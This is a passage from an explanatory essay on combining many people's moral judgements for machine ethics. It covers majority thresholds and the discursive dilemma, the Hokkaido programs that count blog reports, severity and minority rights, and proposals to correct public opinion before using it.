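The proof only requires counting rejections. Suppose that k statements can't all be true, and that more than (k − 1)/k of the judges accept each one. Fewer than 1/k of the judges then reject each statement, so there are fewer rejections in total than there are judges. At least one judge therefore rejected nothing and accepted all k statements. But a consistent judge can't do that, so the k majorities can't all be this large.

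If 21 of 30 judges accept each of three statements, for instance, there are nine rejections per statement and 27 in total, so at least three judges accept all three statements. If only 20 judges accept each statement, there are 30 rejections, just enough for every judge to reject one. This also happens in the three-judge example, where each judge rejects exactly one of the majority's claims. It therefore matters whether a rule requires two-thirds or more than two-thirds. Komuda and colleagues gave two versions of their 2013 rule that differ on this point, although their rule counted categories of consequences, not judges.

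Every majority in the example is exactly two-thirds, so a rule that requires more than two-thirds avoids the contradiction by abstaining on all three questions. Avoiding contradictions in longer arguments requires even larger majorities, above 75% for four statements and above 90% for ten.

A designer can also use unequal thresholds. With 100 judges and three statements, the thresholds have to add up to more than 200. They could be 51 for "this act causes harm", 60 for "this act is not wrong" and 90 for "acts that cause harm are wrong". The high threshold for the general rule is reasonable because accepting a bad rule could affect the verdicts on many acts.

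With an odd number of judges, unequal thresholds can produce a consistent answer to every question. The program could require unanimity for "this act causes harm", answer "no" otherwise, and decide the other two questions by simple majority. But one judge who sees no harm would then overrule all the others on a question of fact. Dietrich and List find a similar solution for one of their examples. It lets a single person get some statements accepted, and they call it "a questionable aggregation rule".

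The program can avoid contradictions and still fail to accept what follows from its own verdicts. Suppose 40 of 100 judges agree with Judge 1, 30 with Judge 2 and 30 with Judge 3. Seventy accept that the act causes harm and 70 accept that acts that cause harm are wrong, but only 40 say that this act is wrong. If the program requires more than two-thirds of the judges to agree, it accepts the first two statements and abstains on the third, which follows from them. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more statements are connected in this way, a single threshold for all of them prevents such gaps only if it requires unanimity.

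### When different people answer each question

The proof assumes that every judge answers every question. *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (Terzopoulou, 2020) gives an example in which some don't. A college board has to decide whether to offer fresh fruit, which only two local farms, A and B, can supply. Eighty per cent of the members oppose a contract with farm B but have no opinion on the fruit or farm A. The other 20% want the fruit, support farm B and oppose farm A. Among the members who answered each question, everyone wants the fruit, everyone rejects farm A and 80% reject farm B. The board would therefore decide to offer fruit but reject both suppliers.

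All three majorities are well above two-thirds, and no member is inconsistent. The proof fails because a member who hasn't rejected a statement may not have answered.

Even unanimous verdicts can contradict each other if completely separate groups judge the statements. Ten people might say that an act causes harm, ten others that acts that cause harm are wrong, and another ten that this act isn't wrong. Each group is unanimous, and nobody has contradicted himself.

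Two incompatible statements are enough to cause the problem. In another of Terzopoulou's examples, two people accept the first statement and don't judge the second, while a third person rejects the first and accepts the second. The first statement passes by two votes to one, and the second by one vote to none. If all three people had judged both statements consistently, the statements could not both have won a majority.

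Counting web cases comes close to using a separate group of people for each act, because the Hokkaido programs search for each act separately. The cases about killing cows may come from farmers, and those about eating them from people describing meals. Even one writer's cases needn't agree. A blogger can truthfully report that one lie ended well and another ended badly, because the reports describe different events rather than answer a general question about lying.

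The guarantee holds again if the program compares the number of acceptances with the whole group instead of with the people who answered. At the college, only the rejection of farm B has the support of more than two-thirds of all members, so the board would make no decision about the fruit or farm A. With a blog archive, the program would abstain on almost everything, because hardly any of the bloggers will have written about a particular act.

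Asking a fixed panel about all the related acts would be more practical. A panel of language models could answer any number of questions, but each model would also have to be consistent, which is doubtful for models that change their verdicts when someone rewords the question.

### Contradictions and odd combinations

The test list that Rzepka and Araki used in 2012 included several pairs of related acts: killing a cow and eating a cow, killing a pig and eating a pig, causing a war and stopping a war, and driving a car and driving after drinking. They did not publish the program's verdicts on these pairs, so the verdicts discussed here are hypothetical.

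A program that called killing a cow bad and eating one good would not be logically contradicting itself, though many people would find the verdicts odd. Someone could eat a cow that died in an accident, or think that a cow shouldn't have been killed but that wasting the meat would be worse. The verdicts conflict only if we assume that the cow was killed for food and that eating a wrongly killed animal is wrong. A program that searches only for the two acts has no information about this principle, so it can't detect the conflict.

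A program could sensibly rate driving a car as good and driving after drinking as bad, as long as the first verdict means only that driving is usually good. If it meant that driving is always good, it would cover drunk driving and contradict the second verdict. A majority of reports supports only the weaker claim, since a majority allows for exceptions. Reading verdicts this way makes strict contradictions between them less common, but a verdict on driving then doesn't settle whether a particular journey is acceptable.

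The program could also judge both causing a war and stopping a war to be bad without contradiction, because someone might stop a war by handing a country over to a tyrant. A designer should still read the sentences that led to these verdicts, in case the program has repeated its error with "preventing a war".

The list also includes "eating a hamburger", which is close to "eating a cow" if the hamburger is beef. Opposite verdicts on these two would be much harder to defend, but they could easily arise, because people probably think of the animal when they write about eating a cow and of a meal when they write about eating a hamburger. If two phrases mean exactly the same thing, opposite verdicts on them do contradict each other.

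### Ways to remove a contradiction

One remedy is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. In the three-judge example, the premises are that the act causes harm and that harmful acts are wrong. A majority accepts each premise, so the program concludes that the act is wrong, although two of the three judges said that it wasn't. The program could instead count only the votes on whether the act is wrong. It would then follow the majority's verdict but have no reasons to offer a user.

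Voting on the premises can also give people a reason to lie. Judge 2 doesn't think the act is wrong but sees the program output that verdict. If he falsely denies that the act causes harm, that premise loses its majority and the program no longer outputs that verdict. Bloggers who don't know that a program is counting their posts don't have this incentive, but crowdworkers who know the procedure might.

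Deciding the premises first is one example of a more general method, in which the program takes the questions in order of priority. It decides each by a vote unless its earlier answers already determine the result. This prevents contradictions, but in the example the outcome depends on which two questions come first:

| Decided by a vote | Derived from those answers |
|---|---|
| The act causes harm; acts that cause harm are wrong | The act is wrong |
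| Acts that cause harm are wrong; the act is not wrong | The act does not cause harm |
| The act causes harm; the act is not wrong | Not all acts that cause harm are wrong |

Each order overturns a different majority. The worst result seems to be deriving the claim that the act does not cause harm, because two moral judgements settle a question of fact. Dietrich and List give an example in which a government first decides to take action against a country, and then decides that action is justified if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. The government must then conclude that the country has the weapons, although most members of the government think it doesn't.

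Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the verdict. Dietrich and List show that the order can matter unless separate votes with the same thresholds would always produce answers that are consistent and include everything that follows from them, in which case the remedy isn't needed.

The program could also take the largest majorities first. This doesn't help in the three-judge example, where all the majorities are equal. With web cases, the largest percentage may come from the smallest sample, so ten positive reports out of ten would take priority over 900 out of 1,000.

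Other methods revise the set of verdicts as a whole. One keeps as many of the majority's verdicts as possible without a contradiction, which *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) defines as a largest consistent subset. In the three-judge example, the program can keep any two of the three verdicts. The three possible results are the three judges' own answers, so the method reproduces the original disagreement. A program that can abstain should probably do so here and show the user the three positions.

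Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, finds both voting on the premises and voting only on the conclusion unsatisfactory. She adapts a technique from artificial intelligence research for combining collections of beliefs, and excludes inconsistent sets of answers from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a wider class of distance-based procedures that came from applying such techniques to group judgements. A simple version chooses the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the judges' answers in total.

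Suppose 80 of 100 judges say that an act is harmful, 65 say that harmful acts are wrong, and 55 say that this act is not wrong. Reversing the answer on harm would add 60 disagreements, because 80 judges would disagree instead of 20. Reversing the answer on the general rule would add 30, and reversing the answer on the act would add only 10. The program would therefore call the act wrong, although 55 judges said it wasn't.

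This seems fairer than an order that the designer picks, because the program gives up the weakest majority. It also doesn't have to change verdicts that don't conflict. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (2015) treats this as a key property called majority preservation, which requires a method to keep the separate majority verdicts if they are consistent. But when they conflict, the verdict on one act can depend on what people said about another. New posts about killing cows could change the program's verdict on hamburgers even if nobody posted anything new about hamburgers.

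All these remedies require information about how the statements are connected. A designer could program in the rule that eating an animal is wrong if killing it was wrong, but this would be a moral rule, and Rzepka and Araki presented their method as needing none. The crowd could vote on this rule too, but the result would be another majority verdict that could contradict the others.

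## What a count of cases leaves out

A program's verdicts can be consistent with one another and still be morally wrong. The positive share doesn't show how serious each consequence was, who suffered it or why the person acted. Suppose a program finds ten reports about racing cars on a public road at night. Nine describe a mildly pleasant evening for the driver, and the tenth describes a pedestrian's death. The positive share is 90%, so the program would judge street racing to be good under every threshold the Hokkaido group tried.

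### Severity

Giving the death more weight can change the verdict, but only if the weight is large enough. If each pleasant evening counts as 1 and the death as w, the weighted share of pleasant evenings is 9/(9 + w). With a two-thirds rule, racing becomes ambiguous when w passes 4.5 and bad when it passes 18. The weights that Rzepka and Araki gave to intensifiers in 2013 are much too small for this, since they raise a match only from 1 to 1.5, which would lower the share to 86%.

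Using Bentham's calculus, as the group plans to do, could justify a much larger weight. The pleasure lasts an evening, while the death takes decades of life from the pedestrian and affects everyone who loved him. But if there were 900 pleasant evenings for each death, w would have to exceed 1,800 for the verdict to be "bad". Enough mild pleasures will outweigh a death at any finite weight the designer chooses.

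Philosophers disagree about whether moral decisions require adding up values at all. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, name John Taurek as the most famous critic of this idea. Opponents of adding can compare people one at a time. On this view, if a pedestrian would lose his life and each driver would lose at most a pleasant evening, the pedestrian's claim takes priority however many drivers there are.

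Defenders of adding up harms and benefits across people can point out that people drive to restaurants even though traffic regularly kills someone, and hardly anyone thinks they should all eat at home. Comparing people one at a time also gives a strange result when the harms are equal. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or a group of five, each of the five has the same claim as the one, so the comparison gives no reason to save the five rather than the one.

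A middle position adds up only those harms that are close enough in seriousness to the worst one. Five deaths then outweigh one, but no number of dull evenings outweighs a death. This is probably closest to what most people believe, although it is hard to say how close is close enough. If enough lost legs outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh those legs, and enough sprains outweigh those fingers, then further steps of this kind may imply that enough dull evenings outweigh a death after all.

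Baum and Slavkovik propose four minimal conditions for combining moral values, including that adding something positive must always raise the total. The share of positive reports fails this condition when every report is positive, because it is already 100%. But the condition doesn't settle the dispute, since a total can keep rising and still stay below a ceiling. If the first pleasant evening counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4 and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death with a weight of 3 then always outweighs the evenings, but the twentieth driver's evening counts for only about two millionths of the first driver's, which seems unfair to the twentieth driver.

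A designer could instead have the program look for grave harms first and count the mild reports only if it finds none. But if a single death were enough to condemn an act, driving, swimming and eating peanuts would all count as bad. The designer would have to decide how often an acceptable act may kill someone. The program would also need the true frequency of deaths, which it can't get from blog posts.

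### Who gains and who loses

Suppose seven burglars write that they enjoyed the money and three victims write that they can no longer sleep. Since 70% of the accounts are positive, burglary counts as good under a two-thirds rule.

The Hokkaido group responded by identifying who acts and who is affected. Komuda and colleagues placed these points of view on a graph with one axis for good or bad consequences and another for pain or pleasure, and assumed, for instance, that hitting is less unpleasant than being hit. They also noted that kicking a ball is more acceptable than kicking a cat, so the program needs information about the object of the act.

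Separating the burglars from the victims gives a positive share of 100% for one group and 0% for the other. The designer still has to combine the two figures. Bentham's calculus weighs the burglar's pleasure against the victim's loss. Many people would say that the burglar's pleasure shouldn't count, because he had no right to the money. But a program can't exclude pleasures from wrongful acts until those acts have been identified, and the count of cases is meant to identify them.

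The program could also require a majority in every affected group. This would stop it from approving burglary, but also from approving a win at chess, a fair fail in an exam or a prison sentence for the burglar, since the person who loses, fails or is sentenced is usually unhappy. For some acts, such as murder, there are also no blog posts by the victims to count.

Punishment is just as hard to interpret. A woman might report her employer's fraud and lose her job for it. Even a program that correctly identifies her as both the person who made the report and the person punished will count the case against reporting fraud. To avoid this, it would also need information about whether she deserved the punishment.

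Komuda and colleagues planned to treat legality and other people's reactions as separate categories, and mentioned lynching as a case where the two differ. Separate counts would at least show that a crowd approved of something illegal, but not which count should prevail. The law is a better guide than the crowd for judging a lynching, but in a country that bans criticism of the government, a critic's friends may be right and the law wrong.

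### Motives and duties

The same act can help someone or exploit him. A man might lend his neighbour the rent to keep him in his home, or in the hope of taking his van if the neighbour can't repay. Either way the neighbour is relieved at first, and if he posts about the loan then, a program that finds the post counts it as positive.

Rzepka and Araki would want a machine judging an act such as "selling a body" to distinguish a woman who does it to become a Hollywood star from one who does it to feed her children. Komuda and colleagues also treated intention as a separate category from motivation, because intention distinguishes murder from accidental killing.

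Asking people about such details doesn't guarantee agreement. Komuda and colleagues gave men aged 20 to 35 a questionnaire with twelve situations, including killing a man accidentally and saving one accidentally. The respondents all agreed on only about 11% of the answers, and at least 75% of them agreed on just over 30% of the answers.

The lender's motive is useful to a robot that has to advise the neighbour before the loan, because a lender who wants the van will probably behave differently when the first payment is late. When judging the loan afterwards, one can reasonably hold that the motive matters only for judging the lender, and that the loan was good if the neighbour ended up better off, even if the lender is a nasty man.

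The designer could add the motive to the search, but longer phrases match fewer posts. The program would also depend on what people say about their own motives, and few bloggers admit that they lent money in order to exploit somebody.

Some wrongs have no bad consequences to report. A woman secretly reads her partner's diary, learns that he isn't having an affair and puts it back. She is relieved and he never finds out, so every report of the incident is positive. Most people would still say she wronged him.

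A designer could add rules about privacy and promises. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) point out in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that a computer can check whether an act breaks a promise without calculating any consequences. But sensible rules have exceptions. They cite the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, including fidelity, gratitude and justice, and allowed one duty to override another. The program would then need a way to decide which duty overrides the other, and the number of posts on each side is a poor guide to that, as it is to how much weight a death should have.

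### People who are outvoted or not counted

In a hypothetical town, 5% of the residents belong to a religious minority, and someone proposes banning them from the public swimming pool. Three-quarters of the other residents approve, and nobody in the minority does. Overall approval is 71%, which meets a two-thirds threshold.

The designer could give each group the same weight. Approval would then be the average of 75% and 0%, or 37.5%, and the ban would be judged bad under thresholds of 40% and 60%. Seth Baum (not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik) discusses this choice in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Giving each individual one vote can lead to a tyranny of the majority, and he cites the United States Senate, where every state has two senators whatever its population, as a design meant to protect the smaller states. But with equal group weights, the result depends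 on how the designer draws the groups. If she divides the town by age, and the minority makes up 5% of each age group, approval averages 71% again.

Another reply is to exempt some questions from majority vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that certain individuals should have the final say on certain issues. For example, if someone believes that nudity is wrong, his phone could block nude images whatever other users think. Sen also proved that no procedure can always guarantee this together with other attractive conditions. Rights still seem the best answer to the swimming pool case, since a right not to be excluded would settle it before anyone counted votes. But adding such rights means giving up the claim that the method needs no moral rules.

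The people whom a program never counts are harder to protect. Seth Baum uses the term "standing" for the question of whose views go into the calculation. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and people not yet born may vastly outnumber those alive today. Animals have no say either. When the Hokkaido program judges "killing a cow", the cow's pain affects the verdict only if a person writes about it. Someone could speak for cows or future generations, but the designer would have to choose that person.

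Some people may have too much influence. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the users who talked to it. Baum writes that a vocal minority taught it to speak vulgarly, although many people didn't want this. He thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

Someone could change the result of a count by changing the population or its opinions. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate a society's values to influence the AI systems that follow them. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he works, includes fertility policy and genocide among the possible methods. If a government killed its opponents, a program that counted the survivors' opinions would find more support for the government than before.

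### From what people report to what is right

These objections all concern what the count omits, so a designer could try to answer them with better data, but even complete data about what people do, feel and approve of would leave the gap between "is" and "ought". In a chapter of *Ethical Data Mining Applications for Socio-Economic Development*, Christen, Alfano and colleagues (2013) discuss this gap in connection with "morality mining", their name for extracting people's moral values and abilities from large collections of data. Such data can show both how a person behaves and how he would like to behave. A man who posts about honesty and lies to his wife may be a hypocrite, or he may be trying to improve. A program that counts both his posts and his lies mixes up his ideal with his failure to live up to it.

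The Hokkaido group's case for imitating the majority rests partly on a theory of conscience. Komuda and colleagues quote the seventeenth-century clergyman Jeremy Taylor, who wrote that conscience is, "in most men, an anticipation of the opinions of others". They also cite psychologists who found that children acquire a conscience by learning emotional patterns from other people. If people form a conscience this way, it is reasonable to think a machine could form something similar from what people write.

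That is a good argument that the method can reproduce ordinary moral opinions. It doesn't show that those opinions are right, because a child can learn cruelty from the people around him in the same way. The stronger argument is Rzepka and Araki's suggestion that imitating millions may be safer than imitating a few. A small group of programmers is unelected and can have odd or self-serving views.

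Seth Baum examines three reasons for basing a machine's ethics on the views of society. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The second is that designers would like to avoid making ethical decisions themselves. The third is that crowds may judge better than individuals. Baum replies that the third argument is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the crowd. Using an outside standard conflicts with the demand for fairness, which was supposed to keep designers from imposing one.

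His main objection is that society has no single overall view for a machine to find. The result depends on whose views the designer includes, how she measures them and how she combines them, and she has to decide this before the machine starts to learn. He didn't discuss the Hokkaido programs, but it is easy to find these decisions in the 2015 version:

| Decision | What Rzepka and Araki chose |
|---|---|
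| Standing | People who wrote in Japanese on one blog service |
| Measurement | Matches with 258 keywords in text that follows the act |
| Aggregation | Equal weight for every match, with a threshold for each verdict |

Measuring the same person in different ways can also give different results. In Baum's example, a car could learn to speed by copying an environmentalist who drives fast, or to save energy by asking her how she ought to drive.

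Rzepka and Araki made another moral choice in 2015 when they gave their planned agent the single rule of always trying to increase the user's well-being but never violating common sense. This rule puts the user first and protects other people's interests only as far as common sense does. If most people think it is acceptable to pay a cleaner badly, the agent may help its user do so.

Baum shows that designers can't avoid ethics by counting opinions, but he concedes that the approach can reduce how far they impose their own views, which has some value. A designer who chooses a blog archive and a threshold has less control over the verdict on lying than one who types in "lying is wrong", as long as she doesn't keep adjusting the threshold until she likes the answers.

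Publishing a program's counts can also change the behaviour it counts. Christen and colleagues expect this because many people behave well only if they think enough others do. If people learn that 80% of their neighbours evade tax, some of the honest 20% may stop paying. If they learn instead that 90% pay, some evaders may start paying out of shame. Christen and colleagues cite an experiment in which hotel guests were more likely to reuse their towels after reading that 75% of guests did so than after a simple appeal. A robot that tells its owner "most people lie about this" could therefore lead to more lying, and later to more posts about lying that other robots would count.

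### Values, uncertainty and opinions

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation to explain why adding up opinions can't replace moral reasoning. *Value aggregation* combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as harm and fairness. *Uncertainty aggregation* combines an option's possible outcomes, or the moral theories that might be correct. *Social aggregation* combines the views of different people.

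Their example of value aggregation is a program that decides whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They mark three features as favourable, neutral or unfavourable for each option:

| Option | Naked child | Public domain | Historical importance | Favourable marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − | 1 |
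| Leave it online | − | + | + | 2 |

If an option needs two favourable marks, leaving the post online is the only permissible option. If one unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The count also depends on how the designer divides the features. Baum and Slavkovik say that the child's nakedness could raise concerns about both dignity and privacy. If these were separate columns, removing the post would also have two favourable marks, and both options would pass the two-mark rule.

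For uncertainty, they use a weighted sum of the form

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c),

where a is the act, c is a possible situation, v is a way of valuing outcomes and Pr(c, v) is the probability of that combination. In other words, the program works out how good the act would be in each situation according to each moral view, multiplies by the probability and adds the results.

A count of consequences is mainly a crude calculation of expected value. It treats each report as an equally probable outcome of the act. If a good outcome is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and s is the share of positive reports, the expected value is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, so a positive share of 70% gives 0.4. The only moral view in the calculation is the one that sets these two values. For the street races the expected value is 0.8, but it falls to −9.1 if a death is worth −100 instead of −1. The program is therefore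 already aggregating values when it marks a death as one negative case, equal in size to one pleasant evening.

The Hokkaido count also includes some social aggregation, because its word lists pick up opinions such as "unforgivable". A count of forum votes consists almost entirely of opinions. Each voter has already weighed the harm, the motive and any broken promises in her own way, and the program receives only the result. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. A reader told that 70% of voters approve can't tell whether those voters thought the harm was small or didn't care about the victim.

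Baum and Slavkovik would let designers keep consulting people, but they want systems whose assumptions are explicit and open to challenge and revision. A counting program could meet this demand fairly well by showing the posts it found, how it marked them and what weights it used. The owner could then see that one of the ten reports about street racing involved a death.

### Correcting the public's views

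Programs that count opinions usually take them as they are. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to correct them first for ignorance, confusion and bias. Their method, which they call artificial improved democracy, would use artificial intelligence to predict what people would say under better conditions. They were inspired by Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

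Their test case is the allocation of kidneys for transplant, for which about 100,000 people in the United States were waiting. They had spoken to a surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to choose a patient. The method has five main steps:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. Clarify the list, add features that ethicists consider relevant and check the result with new participants.
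3. Describe pairs of patients for whom these features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may also choose to flip a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each participant's choices.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and seeing whether their answers differ. They could detect confusion by describing patients with three features or with nine and checking whether a participant's priorities change. They would reduce bias by hiding features such as race, although a postal code can still reveal a lot about a patient's race and wealth. They say they haven't tested all these ideas.

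The proposal has an advantage over counting blog posts because researchers can ask people about relevant features, including motives, and question them again. It also resembles a machine that Rzepka and Araki hoped for, which would warn its users about their cognitive biases. They had started a project to detect common statistical mistakes.

The correction assumes that someone can choose the right information. Suppose 62% of participants say that heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney, but only 48% say so after reading a leaflet on how alcohol dependence develops. With thresholds of 40% and 60%, the verdict changes from "good" to "ambiguous". A leaflet about patients who resumed drinking after a transplant might have raised the figure to 70%. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would use only information that participants themselves consider relevant. That limit is sensible, but people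 may consider both leaflets relevant and still be swayed by the one they read last.

The method also presupposes that people recognise their own biases. In the preliminary surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so removing the influence of these features holds people to their own standards. But if most people in a country believed that religion should matter, the method would list it as relevant and leave its influence in place, and religious minorities would have no protection from a prejudice that the majority openly defends.

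Finally, people's views have to improve as they become more informed and consistent. Seth Baum doubts that this always happens. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks this conclusion is worse than the common-sense view Benatar presumably started with. But Baum's judgment relies on his own moral standard, so the example doesn't show that common sense is right and Benatar wrong.

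Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the corrected judgement only as evidence of what is right, and they want the surgeon to make the decision. If her choice at three in the morning differed from the output of a model of her own corrected views, she would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague, which seems a good use for such a model. A hospital that wanted one policy for all its surgeons would still have to combine the models of many people, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say it is unclear how best to do this. If 550 of 1,000 corrected models selected one patient and 450 the other, the hospital would need to decide whether 55% was enough.
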